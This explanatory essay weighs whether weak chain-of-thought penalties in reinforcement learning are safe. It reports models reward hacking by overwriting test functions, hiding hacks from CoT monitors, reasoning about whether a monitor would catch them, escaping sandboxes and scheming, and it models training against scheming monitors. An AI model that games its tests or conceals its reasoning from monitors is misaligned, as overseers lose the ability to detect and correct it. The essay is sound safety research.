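# Can Penalties on a Model's Chain of Thought Ever Be Safe at Low Strength?

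## What a chain-of-thought penalty is and what "low strength" can mean

A chain-of-thought penalty is a deduction from a language model's training reward, applied when the model's written reasoning shows signs of misbehaviour. If a model is penalised for writing that it is about to cheat and then cheating, it can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, as intended, or by cheating without writing about it. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a penalty can produce this hidden cheating, but researchers still disagree about whether a weak penalty does.

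The chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, explains why safety researchers value it. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each word through a fixed number of layers. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to go through the written text, which acts as working memory. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't strictly need to. And when developers train a model only on whether its final result is correct, nothing directly pushes the CoT to look good, so it can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in their own training.

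A monitor is a model or classifier that scores the CoT, and sometimes the actions too, for misbehaviour. Developers can run one on a deployed model to block or review suspicious actions, which doesn't change the model's weights. A CoT penalty instead uses the score in training, so it affects how the weights are updated.

### How the penalty enters training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses a common version in which the model attempts the same prompt eight times, and the algorithm makes attempts that score above the average of the eight more likely and those that score below it less likely. The algorithm has no information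 about why an attempt scored well.

That makes reward hacking possible, where the model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of remedies for reward hacking, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. It checked each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which held the test cases. The prompt named the function but gave no other details about it. The set-up was deliberately flawed so that if the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. The model could therefore write a version that checked nothing and collect the full reward for a wrong solution. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of cases. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models exploited it on about 79% of evaluation problems.

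The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning to reduce costs, so there was no CoT to read. If there had been one, overwriting the tests would have been a visible hack if the model had written that it could not solve the problem and would overwrite them, and a hidden hack if its reasoning gave no sign of it. Obfuscation is any change in the CoT that makes continuing misbehaviour harder for a monitor to detect, whether or not the model intends it.

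A CoT penalty changes the reward to

R = R_task − λ·m

Here R_task is the reward for the task itself, such as passing the tests. The monitor's score, m, may be either 0 or 1, or a graded level of suspicion. The penalty coefficient λ (lambda) sets how much reward the model loses per unit of suspicion, and R is the remaining reward, which the training algorithm uses. At λ = 0 the monitor has no influence. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) describes the same design, which scores each attempt for suspiciousness and subtracts the score from the reward.

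An example makes λ easier to judge. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used the test-overwriting task with a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, so an unpenalised hack earns 3.5. When hacking starts to spread, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly, which makes an honest attempt worth about 1.55 on average. If a monitor that is right 90% of the time, with random errors, imposes a penalty of 3.0, the average reward falls to 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so honesty is rewarded more. The break-even penalty is roughly 2.4. With a penalty of 1.0, a hack still earns 2.6 on average, compared with 1.45 for an honest attempt. *Steering RL Training* reports a run that failed in this way. The monitor caught most of the hacks, but their average reward after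 the penalty was still high enough for training to reinforce them.

So a penalty can be too small to do anything useful. The calculation above also assumes that the monitor's mistakes stay random. A hack that the monitor consistently misses has m = 0 and earns the full 3.5 whatever the value of λ, because the formula penalizes only what the monitor detects.

No single value of λ counts as low in every training setup. A coefficient of 1 is modest where a hack earns 3.5 but severe where it earns 1. Many training algorithms also rescale rewards within each group of attempts, and Zhou and Tao warn that equal coefficients on differently built penalties do not necessarily exert equal pressure. The effect of a penalty also depends on KL regularisation, a term in training that keeps the model close to its starting version and whose strength is usually written β. A penalty that barely changes a model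 under strong regularisation could change it a lot under weak regularisation. "Dose" is a better word than "coefficient" for the total pressure on the CoT, which depends on the size of the penalty, the number of samples it touches and how long it lasts.

### The result that began the dispute

In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which reported that frontier reasoning models were hacking real coding environments. Some models ended the program before the tests could fail it, and one decompiled leftover files that contained the solution. A monitor that read the CoT caught such behaviour far better than one that saw only the actions. The obvious next step was to add the CoT monitor to the reward.

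In the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), relatively low levels of optimisation under the penalty produced a more capable agent that hacked no more than the unpenalised baseline. Further into training, the agent wrote harmless-looking reasoning but still hacked. OpenAI also built a toy task with one simple, easily verified hack so that the researchers could count the cheating directly. The penalised agent hacked less on this task than it would have without the penalty, but still at a fairly high rate, and its hacks did not trigger the monitor. Zhou and Tao's summary is that the penalty can suppress the visible evidence faster than the behaviour.

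Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ran an independent test modelled on OpenAI's toy task. They gave a small model, with 7 billion parameters, short programming problems with two visible tests and one hidden test, so that code written only to pass the visible tests would fail the hidden one. The model was rewarded for passing the visible tests and received a bonus when the monitor judged its reasoning honest, which amounts to a penalty for being flagged. It hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then went back to hacking while the monitor judged its CoT honest. The researchers had first trained the model on a few examples of test-hacking so that it would explore the option, and the 400-step figure should not be assumed to hold for other systems. OpenAI also reported an early benefit followed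 by concealed hacking.

It is less clear how broadly the original result applies. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, relays an objection from Josh Levy, who noticed that OpenAI's training monitor could read the agent's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits. The researchers chose this setup to study pressure on the CoT in isolation. Levy objects that it made concealment the easiest option, since the agent only had to clean up its reasoning and could leave the hack itself unchanged. If the monitor had read everything, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the hack. That seems a fair limit on the result, though it is a conjecture about an experiment OpenAI did not report.

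Baker and colleagues advised against "strong" optimisation pressure on the CoT, and much of the later argument is about what counts as "strong". Mowshowitz concludes from the paper that developers should never train on the method they use to find out what the model is thinking. In his reading, even a remarkably small amount of pressure is "too much". But the paper also reports an improvement at low levels of optimisation, which gives some reason to hope that a weak penalty could be safe. Four months later, Korbak and colleagues, who included several of the OpenAI researchers, still listed the kinds and amounts of pressure that a CoT can tolerate as an open question.

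### What people mean by a weak penalty

"Low strength" covers at least three proposals, which rest on different hopes and could fail for different reasons.

Low strength can mean **a small coefficient**, where the monitor scores every sample throughout training but λ is low. This is meant to discourage hacking slightly while leaving the model little to gain by hiding it. In the formula, turning a visible hack into a hidden one gains the model λ·m, so a smaller λ reduces the incentive to hide hacks. It also reduces the penalty for visible hacks by the same amount. The proposal therefore needs a range of λ in which the deduction is large enough to change the model's behaviour but too small to teach it evasion, and the formula doesn't guarantee that such a range exists. Wong and colleagues ran into this tension. Their monitors had to intervene enough to hold hacking down, but frequent or heavy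 penalties made the monitor dominate the reward and encouraged evasion. Their monitors judged the model's outputs and not a CoT, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

**A penalty can be applied only early in training, or to only a few samples.** λ may then be large, but the model meets the penalty only in the first hundred steps, say, or on one sample in ten. (A deduction of 3 on a tenth of the hacks lowers the average reward as much as a deduction of 0.3 on all of them, though each update looks quite different.) The case for stopping early depends on the model learning not to hack before it learns to fool the monitor. Mowshowitz, a critic of the practice, describes that order when he says that fooling the monitor earns the most reward but is a harder solution to find than not hacking. If so, a developer might remove the penalty after the model has learned to behave and before it has learned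 to hide. In the runs by Anwar and colleagues, the developer would have had to do this by about step 400. A developer has to know when that point is near, and has to hope that the good behaviour survives once hacking is rewarded again.

**A monitor can be used only to filter**, in which case its score never enters R. With screening, the developer drops flagged samples so they contribute nothing to the training update. *Steering RL Training* compared this with a penalty, which, unlike screening, pushes the model away from hacking when it catches a hack. With validation, the developer leaves the training samples alone and uses the detector only to accept or reject a finished model or a saved checkpoint. Matt MacDermott argues for this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). In both versions, the hope is that no attempt loses reward for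 being caught, so training never directly rewards evasion. Whether selection alone can bring back the pressure to evade is a separate question, and the answer may differ between filtering samples and filtering whole models.

A developer can also combine these, for example by using a small coefficient for a short time on top of screening. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists the size of the penalty, the strength of KL regularisation and the choice between training and validation as separate design decisions. If we had evidence that a brief penalty is harmless, we would still know little about a tiny one applied throughout training.

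### Less misbehaviour, or less evidence of it

Judging any of these proposals requires knowing the hack rate, the share of attempts in which the model misbehaves, and the share of those hacks that a monitor can catch. The second quantity is what matters most in practice for monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from its CoT. Developers can most easily see a third quantity, the flag rate, which is the share of attempts that the monitor marks as suspicious. Leaving false alarms aside, the flag rate equals the hack rate multiplied by the share of hacks caught.

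Take a model that hacks in 50 of every 100 attempts, with a monitor that catches 90% of the hacks. The monitor raises 45 flags. After training with a CoT penalty, there are four simple possibilities, shown here with invented figures:

| | The monitor still catches 90% of hacks | The monitor now catches 10% of hacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking falls to 5 in 100 attempts** | 4.5 flags: the penalty worked | 0.5 flags: less hacking, and most of what remains is hidden |
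| **Hacking stays at 50 in 100 attempts** | 45 flags: the penalty failed, and the developer can see it | 5 flags: the hacking continues out of sight |

The flag rate falls sharply in three of the four cells. Full success gives 4.5 flags and pure concealment gives 5, a difference too small to notice in a noisy training run. The lowest count comes from a model that has partly improved and partly learned to hide, which roughly matches OpenAI's account of its penalised agent on the toy task.

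Zhou and Tao produced this ambiguity in an experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model against two penalties based on how early in its reasoning the model settles on its final answer, with three runs for each penalty. Runs with the same penalty differed only in their random seed. By the end, the median penalty score was zero in all six runs, but the share of attempts that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94%. Judged by the score alone, even the worst run would have looked like a success. The scores measure early commitment to an answer rather than suspicious intent in the text, so the experiment didn't test an ordinary CoT monitor.

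Measuring the hack rate therefore requires something other than the monitor used in training. Experiments use hidden tests. Commercial training may have no such ground truth, and the nearest substitute is a held-out detector, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only to check the result.

Detection rates also need a baseline, since a CoT can be uninformative even without a penalty. Yan and Hewitt trained three models on rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, such as exceeding a word limit or passing only some of the tests, and put no pressure on the CoT. The models hacked in 87% of cases on average, and the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. A low detection rate after a penalty is evidence against the penalty only if the same model, trained without it, would have been easier to catch.

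## The case that no penalty is safe, however weak

Some critics reject CoT penalties at any strength. They can accept that a small penalty does less damage than a large one, but they object that even a small one pushes the model towards misbehaviour the monitor can't see and compromises the tool a developer would use to find out how far the model has moved.

### Goodhart's law applied to thoughts

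This objection rests on Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *The Most Forbidden Technique* repeats a classic example from OpenAI's paper. If a government that wants fewer rats pays a bounty for rat tails, people will farm rats, and the number of tails will no longer be a fair measure of how many wild rats have been killed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the same reasoning to an AI's thoughts in 2022, more than two years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, is about a developer who trains a system against a detector of unaligned thoughts, meaning thoughts aimed at ends the developer doesn't want. He wrote that such training partly produces more aligned thoughts, but is also "partially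 optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". He claims that this harm always accompanies the benefit, and he names no level of pressure below which the harm disappears.

Elsewhere on the list, Yudkowsky gives reasons for expecting the harm to matter. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns from their ratings learns the errors too. The same is presumably true of a language model used as a monitor, and a model in training can learn to exploit consistent errors. Yudkowsky also argues that developers have no general method for giving a system a chosen inner property. They can reward only what they can observe, which for a CoT penalty is the absence of a flag.

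In March 2025, Mowshowitz turned the warning into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method the model uses to reach it or on the technique they use to analyse that method, because such training teaches the model to defeat the technique. A CoT penalty of any size breaks this rule.

Mowshowitz applies the rule to indirect pressure as well. If information from the monitor affects a model in any way, he counts that as pressure on the CoT. OpenAI's researchers had raised a mild version of this worry. They repaired training environments in which the monitor had found hacks, and noted that this might exert "a very slight evolutionary pressure" by leaving in place the hacks the monitor couldn't find. They had seen no evidence of the effect. Mowshowitz admits that avoiding all such pressure is really hard, so the rule is better read as an ideal than as a description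 of what any developer does.

### The argument in four steps

In terms of the reward formula, R = R_task − λ·m, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some misbehaviour escapes the monitor, so its m is lower than that of misbehaviour the monitor catches.
2. For any λ above zero, misbehaviour that escapes therefore earns more than equally successful misbehaviour that doesn't.
3. Training makes attempts that earn more reward more common.
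4. Therefore, as training goes on, a growing share of the remaining misbehaviour is of the kind that the monitor misses, and the CoT becomes less useful as evidence.

In the test-overwriting task described earlier, a hack is worth 3.5 and an honest attempt is worth about 1.55 on average. Suppose, for simplicity, that a monitor flags every visible hack but no hidden hacks or honest attempts.

| Penalty coefficient | Visible hack | Honest attempt | Hidden hack |
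|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 3.5 | 1.55 | 3.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.55 | 3.5 |
| λ = 3 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 3.5 |

The hidden hack earns the most reward at both positive values of λ, and it would at any other positive value. In the middle row, a penalty of 0.5 is too small to make honesty earn more than visible hacking, but it already makes hidden hacking earn more than either. On these figures, weakening the penalty doesn't remove the incentive to hide the hack.

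The first premise is hard to dispute, since no monitor is perfect. But training can reinforce only what the model tries, so a hidden hack that never occurs can't spread. Critics answer that commercial training involves so many attempts that rare behaviour will turn up. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, gives an example in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview. He says that, according to Anthropic's documentation, its Mythos model could get around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 0.1% of attempts. At the scale of that training, he says, this comes to tens of thousands of attempts.

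The second premise is weaker than it looks, because it compares hacks that succeed equally often. A model that has to write out a plan to carry out a difficult hack may fail more often when it leaves the plan out. The hidden hack then earns less than 3.5 on average, and if λ is small enough, avoiding the penalty may not make up the difference. The four steps assume that hiding the plan doesn't make the hack less likely to succeed. That is plausible for overwriting a test function, which takes one line of thought, but much less plausible for a long, intricate hack.

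Even if every premise holds, the conclusion doesn't establish how quickly a penalty would make the CoT stop being useful, which could take 400 steps or 4 million. Working out how λ affects that speed needs a separate formal model. People who hold this view tend to say that a model will "eventually" learn to hide, but training runs end, and a developer only needs a penalty that is safe until then. Mowshowitz answers that the pressure accumulates, and that it counts even when the monitor's findings shape some other model. That would matter if each generation of models inherited habits from the last, but he asserts the accumulation without measuring it.

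The conclusion can also hold when misbehaviour falls overall, as it did on OpenAI's toy task. Whether a developer should welcome fewer but hidden hacks depends on what those hacks are.

### Why the model needs no intent to deceive

The argument holds even if the model has no wish to mislead anyone and no information about the monitor. A model's attempts at the same task vary, and only some of them mention the hack in their reasoning. If the attempts that don't mention it score slightly higher, training makes them more common, just as breeding changes a population without any animal planning it. Marius Hobbhahn, also of Apollo Research, interpreted OpenAI's result this way. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls it a clear demonstration that misalignment probably doesn't come from a model being "evil". The model had found a better way to reach its goal, one that nobody intended.

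Schoen describes a failed training run that shows how readily written reasoning adapts to reward. The set-up accidentally rewarded the model for making a faulty call to a software tool at the end of its task. Each time, the tool returned instructions for calling it correctly, with an example. The model reasoned that the instructions were not meant for it and made the same faulty call a hundred times in a row. Nobody had penalised its CoT. This is an anecdote from an interview and does not measure the effect of a particular λ, but it makes it more plausible that a CoT can change to suit a reward without any plan to deceive.

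Some models do reason about monitors, which could make matters worse. Schoen recalls OpenAI's o3 considering whether to use code in a scenario that forbade it, and deciding against it because a monitor would probably catch it. The decision was right, but the reason for it wouldn't apply where the model expected no monitor. Researchers often make tests more realistic when models recognise them, but Schoen points out that this can't help here, since whether anyone will catch the model is a real fact about its situation.

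### If the argument is right, why train on outputs?

The four steps apply just as well to a grader who reads answers as to a monitor that reads the CoT. Some bad answers look good to the grader, those answers get more reward than bad answers that look bad, and training makes them more common. Anyone who follows Mowshowitz's rule therefore needs to explain why outputs are exempt.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to training on outputs as well. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people's ratings of answers shape the reward, a uniquely terrible way to align a model. He thinks it fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to find and correct. He would rather learn how models represent concepts internally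 and write the desired goal into the model directly, with no detector to train against. The essay considers this probably intractable. Wentworth's position is the most consistent one available to an opponent of CoT penalties, but it counts against most of the training that developers now rely on, including the training on outputs that Mowshowitz recommends. It gives a developer who is going to train on something no reason to exempt the CoT in particular.

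Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, starts from the same observation but draws the opposite conclusion. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* he writes that all training applies pressure to some proxy for desired behaviour. By convention, developers may apply that pressure to behaviour but not to the CoT, and hardly anyone applies it to the model's internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for these limits and warns against "an isolated demand for rigor". He considers it an empirical question whether a proxy still works under that pressure, and thinks a ban on one kind of proxy requires evidence that it is worse than the ones developers already use.

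Nanda was defending research on internals, such as training with probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), not CoT penalties. He says that training on final answers and training on the CoT look alike at first glance, "but it turns out there's a big difference". So he accepts the experimental case against training on the CoT, and his argument counts only against a ban based solely on Goodhart's law. But a supporter of weak penalties can still use his standard to ask whether the evidence against strong penalties applies to weak ones.

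Schoen answered that the demand isn't isolated, because it rests on having a held-out detector. A model's internal activity produces its reasoning, which produces its behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can check the CoT to see whether the model has improved or only learned to look better. A developer who trains on the CoT has to check the internals instead, and one who trains on the internals has nothing left to check. If bad behaviour then disappears from view, the obvious possibility is that the internals have become obfuscated.

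This gives Mowshowitz's rule the justification that the four steps don't. Developers who train on outputs can no longer rely on them as a test, but the CoT is a good replacement. If they train on the CoT too, they have to fall back on methods that are not yet dependable. Nanda himself writes that "we don't have lie detectors that I trust". Schoen's argument also doesn't depend on the word "eventually". Even if a weak penalty caused no concealment, the developer couldn't confirm that from a falling flag rate and would need some other detector.

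In his rejoinder, Nanda objected that this argument relied heavily on the term "held-out detector". Interpretability includes many techniques, and training against one may leave others intact. If a simple probe stops working, a more complex one may still work, and a developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably train a fresh one afterwards. He worries more about retraining the probe repeatedly during the run, since that puts pressure on "the property of being probeable". The same concern seems to apply if developers try to repair CoT penalties by updating the monitor whenever the model starts to fool it. Each update closes one gap, but repeated updates put pressure on whether the CoT can be read at all.

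A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* offers what may be the most defensible version of the ban. The commenter concedes that desired behaviour in training is also only a proxy, so no strong principle separates it from the CoT. But the commenter argues that developers should keep some test that they never train on, or on anything similar, and that the CoT is the best candidate. The ban would then lapse if a better test came along. The essay's author is not sure that a held-out test is so essential, and observes that parents don't usually avoid teaching children to behave in order to have something left to test them on. The author admits that the analogy isn't clean. Parents also see their children in many situations they never prepared them for, which is a sort of held-out test.

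The CoT is an imperfect test even when nobody trains on it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, agrees that developers would probably do better not to optimise it, but warns that this is no panacea. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its deception out of the CoT. Schoen calls CoT monitoring "necessary but not sufficient". A penalty can destroy less information if the CoT reveals little to begin with, which somewhat weakens the case for avoiding penalties.

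### Who has to show what

Schoen also objects that AI companies assume a technique causes no obfuscation until someone shows that it does, an arrangement he calls "completely unreasonable". He says that Anthropic at first optimised the CoT, and that OpenAI had to write a paper to establish that doing so was dangerous. OpenAI still uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model on examples of reasoning about written safety rules. This isn't a penalty, but it does shape the CoT, and Schoen says that OpenAI has not shown that the method avoids obfuscation.

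Nanda replied that demonstrating obfuscation is the easy part, since outside researchers can run the experiment. They can test a technique in general, but they seldom see the raw CoT from a particular company's training run, or the versions of the model from before and after a given stage. One commenter on the essay who had access to o3 from before its safety training reports that its reasoning lacked the extreme repetition of odd words found in the later version. The commenter adds that this doesn't prove the safety training was responsible. Under the present arrangement, obfuscation from weak penalties would be the most likely to go unnoticed, because a small effect takes more runs to detect, and a company that looks briefly and finds nothing can carry on.

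### Spending evidence on minor faults

A company under pressure to fix reward hacking has a reason to make the visible cases go away. Schoen compares this with a scene in the television series *The Wire*, in which police commanders demand a quick drug seizure they can display, although it will expose the informants on whom the larger investigation depends. He fears that a company could eliminate 95% of its reward hacking and be left with the 5% that is hardest to spot, while all its metrics improved. He also gives the example of OpenAI models that had kept communicating through message boards. If those models had another channel that OpenAI never found, punishing them for using the one it did find would reinforce their use of the other. Schoen was answering a question about severe penalties for bad actions, but a mild penalty on the CoT would also favour the undetected cases, though by less.

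Penalties are most worrying when they target a minor fault but could remove evidence of a serious one. In the discussion of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a commenter fears that developers will optimise the CoT to fix ordinary product problems and then have no readable evidence when a model is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). This would lead to errors in risk assessment. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that pressure on properties a developer meant to hold out from training can make its evaluations radically misleading.

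*When should we train against a scheming monitor* raises the reasonable objection to preserving evidence in this way that leaving known misbehaviour in a model tells a developer little that is new. The thousandth CoT that mentions the same test-tampering trick adds almost nothing to the first, and the model keeps tampering with tests. This would be enough to justify a penalty if the penalty affected only the fault it targeted. But critics fear that a model penalised for mentioning one trick becomes less likely to mention others, including some the developer has never seen.

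## The case that limited penalties can be safe

Defenders of limited pressure on the chain of thought mostly agree that a penalty rewards hiding misbehaviour as well as stopping it, but they doubt that the model must end up hiding it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* offers a "weak current guess" that developers should train on some detectors of misbehaviour, and maybe many, if they carefully choose both the detectors and how to respond to a detection.

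The AI industry's guidance is also looser than Mowshowitz's ban. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers should, "all else equal", prefer not to train CoTs to "look nice". A good enough reason can override such a preference. The Forum also treats CoT monitoring as one of several layers of defence, because monitoring misses harms that need no complex reasoning.

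### What existing training shows

Developers already train models on proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for the behaviour they want. In the original version of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft against a written principle and revises it. The developer trains the model on the revised answers, then uses a second model's ratings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as a reward. These judgements are fallible, so Goodhart's law suggests that training on them should produce a model that only looks harmless. The essay's author thinks, however, that current models are helpful and honest in most contexts. A model that starts out mostly aligned also has less to hide when developers introduce a penalty.

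This record supports CoT penalties less than it first appears to, because the judges in these methods rate outputs. The author notes that OpenAI, in its paper on deliberative alignment, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic have said that the judge doesn't see the CoT. The exceptions to the record also weaken the case. The author cites a list by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that includes overselling incomplete work and making failures less obvious, which are the faults one would expect if training rewarded looking good. The record is still evidence against the idea that training on any imperfect proxy soon produces a model that is bad throughout and hides it.

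Training can put pressure on the CoT even when the reward doesn't include it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still produce obfuscated reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. Since developers who train on outputs can't assume the CoT is free of pressure, the practical question is how much harm a small penalty adds. That harm could still be too great, because the penalty adds to any existing pressure.

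A critic quoted in the essay describes a problem for systems that keep learning after their initial training, with a fixed judge to keep them well behaved. If the optimisation against the judge is powerful, the system will find ways to fool it. If it is weak, the rest of the training will slowly carry the system so far from good behaviour that slight corrections can't bring it back. The essay responds that drift and correction could settle into a stable cycle, especially with several different judges. Neither side offers measurements. But the critic's second possibility is a real difficulty for a small penalty coefficient, which might avoid teaching concealment only because it is too weak to teach anything that lasts.

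### Keeping some detectors for testing

The essay's author accepts much of the critics' argument about held-out detectors, and would train on some detectors and keep others for evaluation.

This works only if the two sets miss different kinds of hacks. Suppose the training monitor misses a certain kind of hack. A held-out detector that catches 70% of those hacks will soon alert the developer, who can retrain. A second monitor built from a similar model with a similar prompt may miss nearly all of them, even though the developer never trained on it.

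Bronson Schoen worried that a developer who trains on the CoT has only the model's internals left to check. The essay suggests that a developer could also check later outcomes, such as whether an agent's work still looks good after months of operation. This is a good reply for reward hacking, because a hidden test exposes a solution that doesn't work even if the reasoning behind it looks innocent. It is a much weaker reply for a model that is waiting for an opportunity and has so far done nothing wrong, because the CoT may hold the only evidence of its intent.

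The author even suggests that with enough variety, a developer might train on every detector and hold none out. A commenter replied that developers should give up held-out tests only in a "break glass in case of emergency" situation. That seems right, since without such a test the developer couldn't tell whether there had been enough variety.

### Ordinary faults and scheming

The essay supports training out careless work and reward hacking more strongly than training out scheming. It says developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it at all. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor* similarly singles out "diffuse" threats, which happen often and do little harm each time, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Training against examples that a monitor has found could make the model more dependable for safety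 research.

It is uncertain how far success with ordinary faults would carry over to scheming. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* describes an experiment in which researchers would collect examples of a model's reward hacking and try to train it away. If that took a very large number of examples, there would be little reason for optimism about scheming, where a developer may catch only a few suspicious acts. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because a scheming model might have reasons to fake improvement that an ordinary reward hacker lacks.

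### Retraining instead of a bare penalty

The essay offers poor support for penalties in general. Its author lists classifying and penalising reward hacks as a possible response to misbehaviour, but calls this "pretty likely to teach hard-to-detect misbehavior".

The author prefers targeted retraining. When a monitor flags an attempt, a language model describes the fault at several levels of generality. The developer draws one or more principles from these descriptions, then uses Constitutional AI or deliberative alignment to teach the model to follow them. In the test-overwriting task, the model might train on examples that reason from a principle such as "do not alter the checks on your own work", rather than simply lose 3 points for a flagged attempt. This could produce less concealment than a penalty because the examples show the model what to do, and the principle also covers hacks that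 the monitor would miss. The author does not compare the two methods experimentally, and concedes that the way deliberative-alignment examples are produced may not adapt easily to every fault a monitor finds.

The evidence is firmer that some pressure on the CoT can make it more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sampled several attempts at the same prompt and rewarded a CoT when it made its own output more likely than the other attempts' CoTs did. An attempt that ended in a hack would therefore score well if its reasoning pointed specifically to that hack. The training used no monitor and did not require labelling any behaviour as good or bad. A second term limited how far the model could change which outputs followed from a given CoT, which discouraged it from developing a private code.

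Anwar and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to hack programming tests while evading a monitor. The model hacked in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. After the new training, averaged over five runs, it hacked in 26.6% of attempts and the monitor caught 37.4% of the hacks. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Hidden hacks fell from about 85 in every 100 attempts to about 17. So concealment learned from a penalty isn't always permanent, at least in a small model on short problems. But most of the remaining hacks still escaped, and the result doesn't support using a penalty, because they kept monitor feedback out of the reward, partly so that the model would have no particular monitor to evade.

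### A model of the gamble

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* sets out when training against a monitor is worth the risk. Before a training run, the developer doesn't know what kind of model the run will produce. With probability A, the model is aligned. With probability W, it is a "weak schemer", which the monitor catches at least some of the time. With probability S, it is a "strong schemer", which evades the monitor. These are the only possibilities, so A + W + S = 1.

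Suppose that training against the monitor eliminates weak schemers and does nothing else. Aligned models and strong schemers then share all the probability in their old proportions, and the chance of a strong schemer becomes

S / (A + S)

The chance of a strong schemer after training, S/(A + S), is larger than S because A + S is less than 1. The chance of an aligned model rises by the same factor. The post's example puts W at 0.6 and assumes that S is at most 0.1. If S is 0.1, then A is 0.3, and training multiplies both chances by 2.5, raising the chance of an aligned model to 0.3/0.4, or 75%, and the chance of a strong schemer to 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

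A penalty can leave a developer with a scheming model that the monitor misses, even if no model learns to hide. A commenter points out that restarting training whenever the monitor detected scheming would have the same result, provided the runs were independent. The developer would keep the first model that raised no alarm, and some of the models that raise no alarm are strong schemers.

The hope is that training does more than eliminate, and turns models that would have schemed into aligned ones. The post's author represents this with a generalisation coefficient, R (unrelated to the reward R in the penalty formula). It compares the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training with the ratio before:

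R = (A_after / S_after) / (A / S)

If R = 1, training leaves the ratio unchanged, as in the calculation above. If R is above 1, training favours aligned models, perhaps because the monitor is hard to fool. If R is below 1, training favours strong schemers. With the weak schemers gone, the chance of a strong schemer is

S_after = S / (S + R·A)

This is no larger than the original S only if S + R·A is at least 1, which means that

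R ≥ 1 + W/A

In the example, R must be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3.

| | Aligned | Weak schemer | Strong schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| **After, R = 1** | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| **After, R = 2** | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| **After, R = 3** | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| **After, R = 6** | 95% | 0% | 5% |

A coefficient of 3 is a demanding standard. In the row for R = 3, all of the 60% has moved to the aligned column. If training never reforms a strong schemer, breaking even requires every weak schemer to become aligned. If 90% of them became aligned and 10% became strong schemers, R would be 1.75 and the chance of a strong schemer would rise from 10% to 16%.

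The formula also implies that a developer should be more cautious when the monitor finds more scheming. With W at 0.1 and A at 0.8, R needs to be only 1.125. One might expect the opposite, since more examples ought to make the training more effective. The post's author replies that this depends on where the examples come from. Many examples from one version of the model may well help. But if many separately trained versions scheme, W is high, and some of those versions would probably become strong schemers under pressure.

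This model has no penalty coefficient and assumes that training eliminates every weak schemer. It can be extended to a weaker penalty that eliminates only some of them. If W falls from 60% to 50%, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1 + 0.1/0.3, or about 1.33. This lower threshold doesn't by itself favor low strength, because a weaker penalty also converts fewer models, so R should be closer to 1 too. If no strong schemers reform, the test at every strength is whether any of the probability lost by the weak schemers goes to the strong schemers. Low strength helps only if the first models to change are the ones that become honest.

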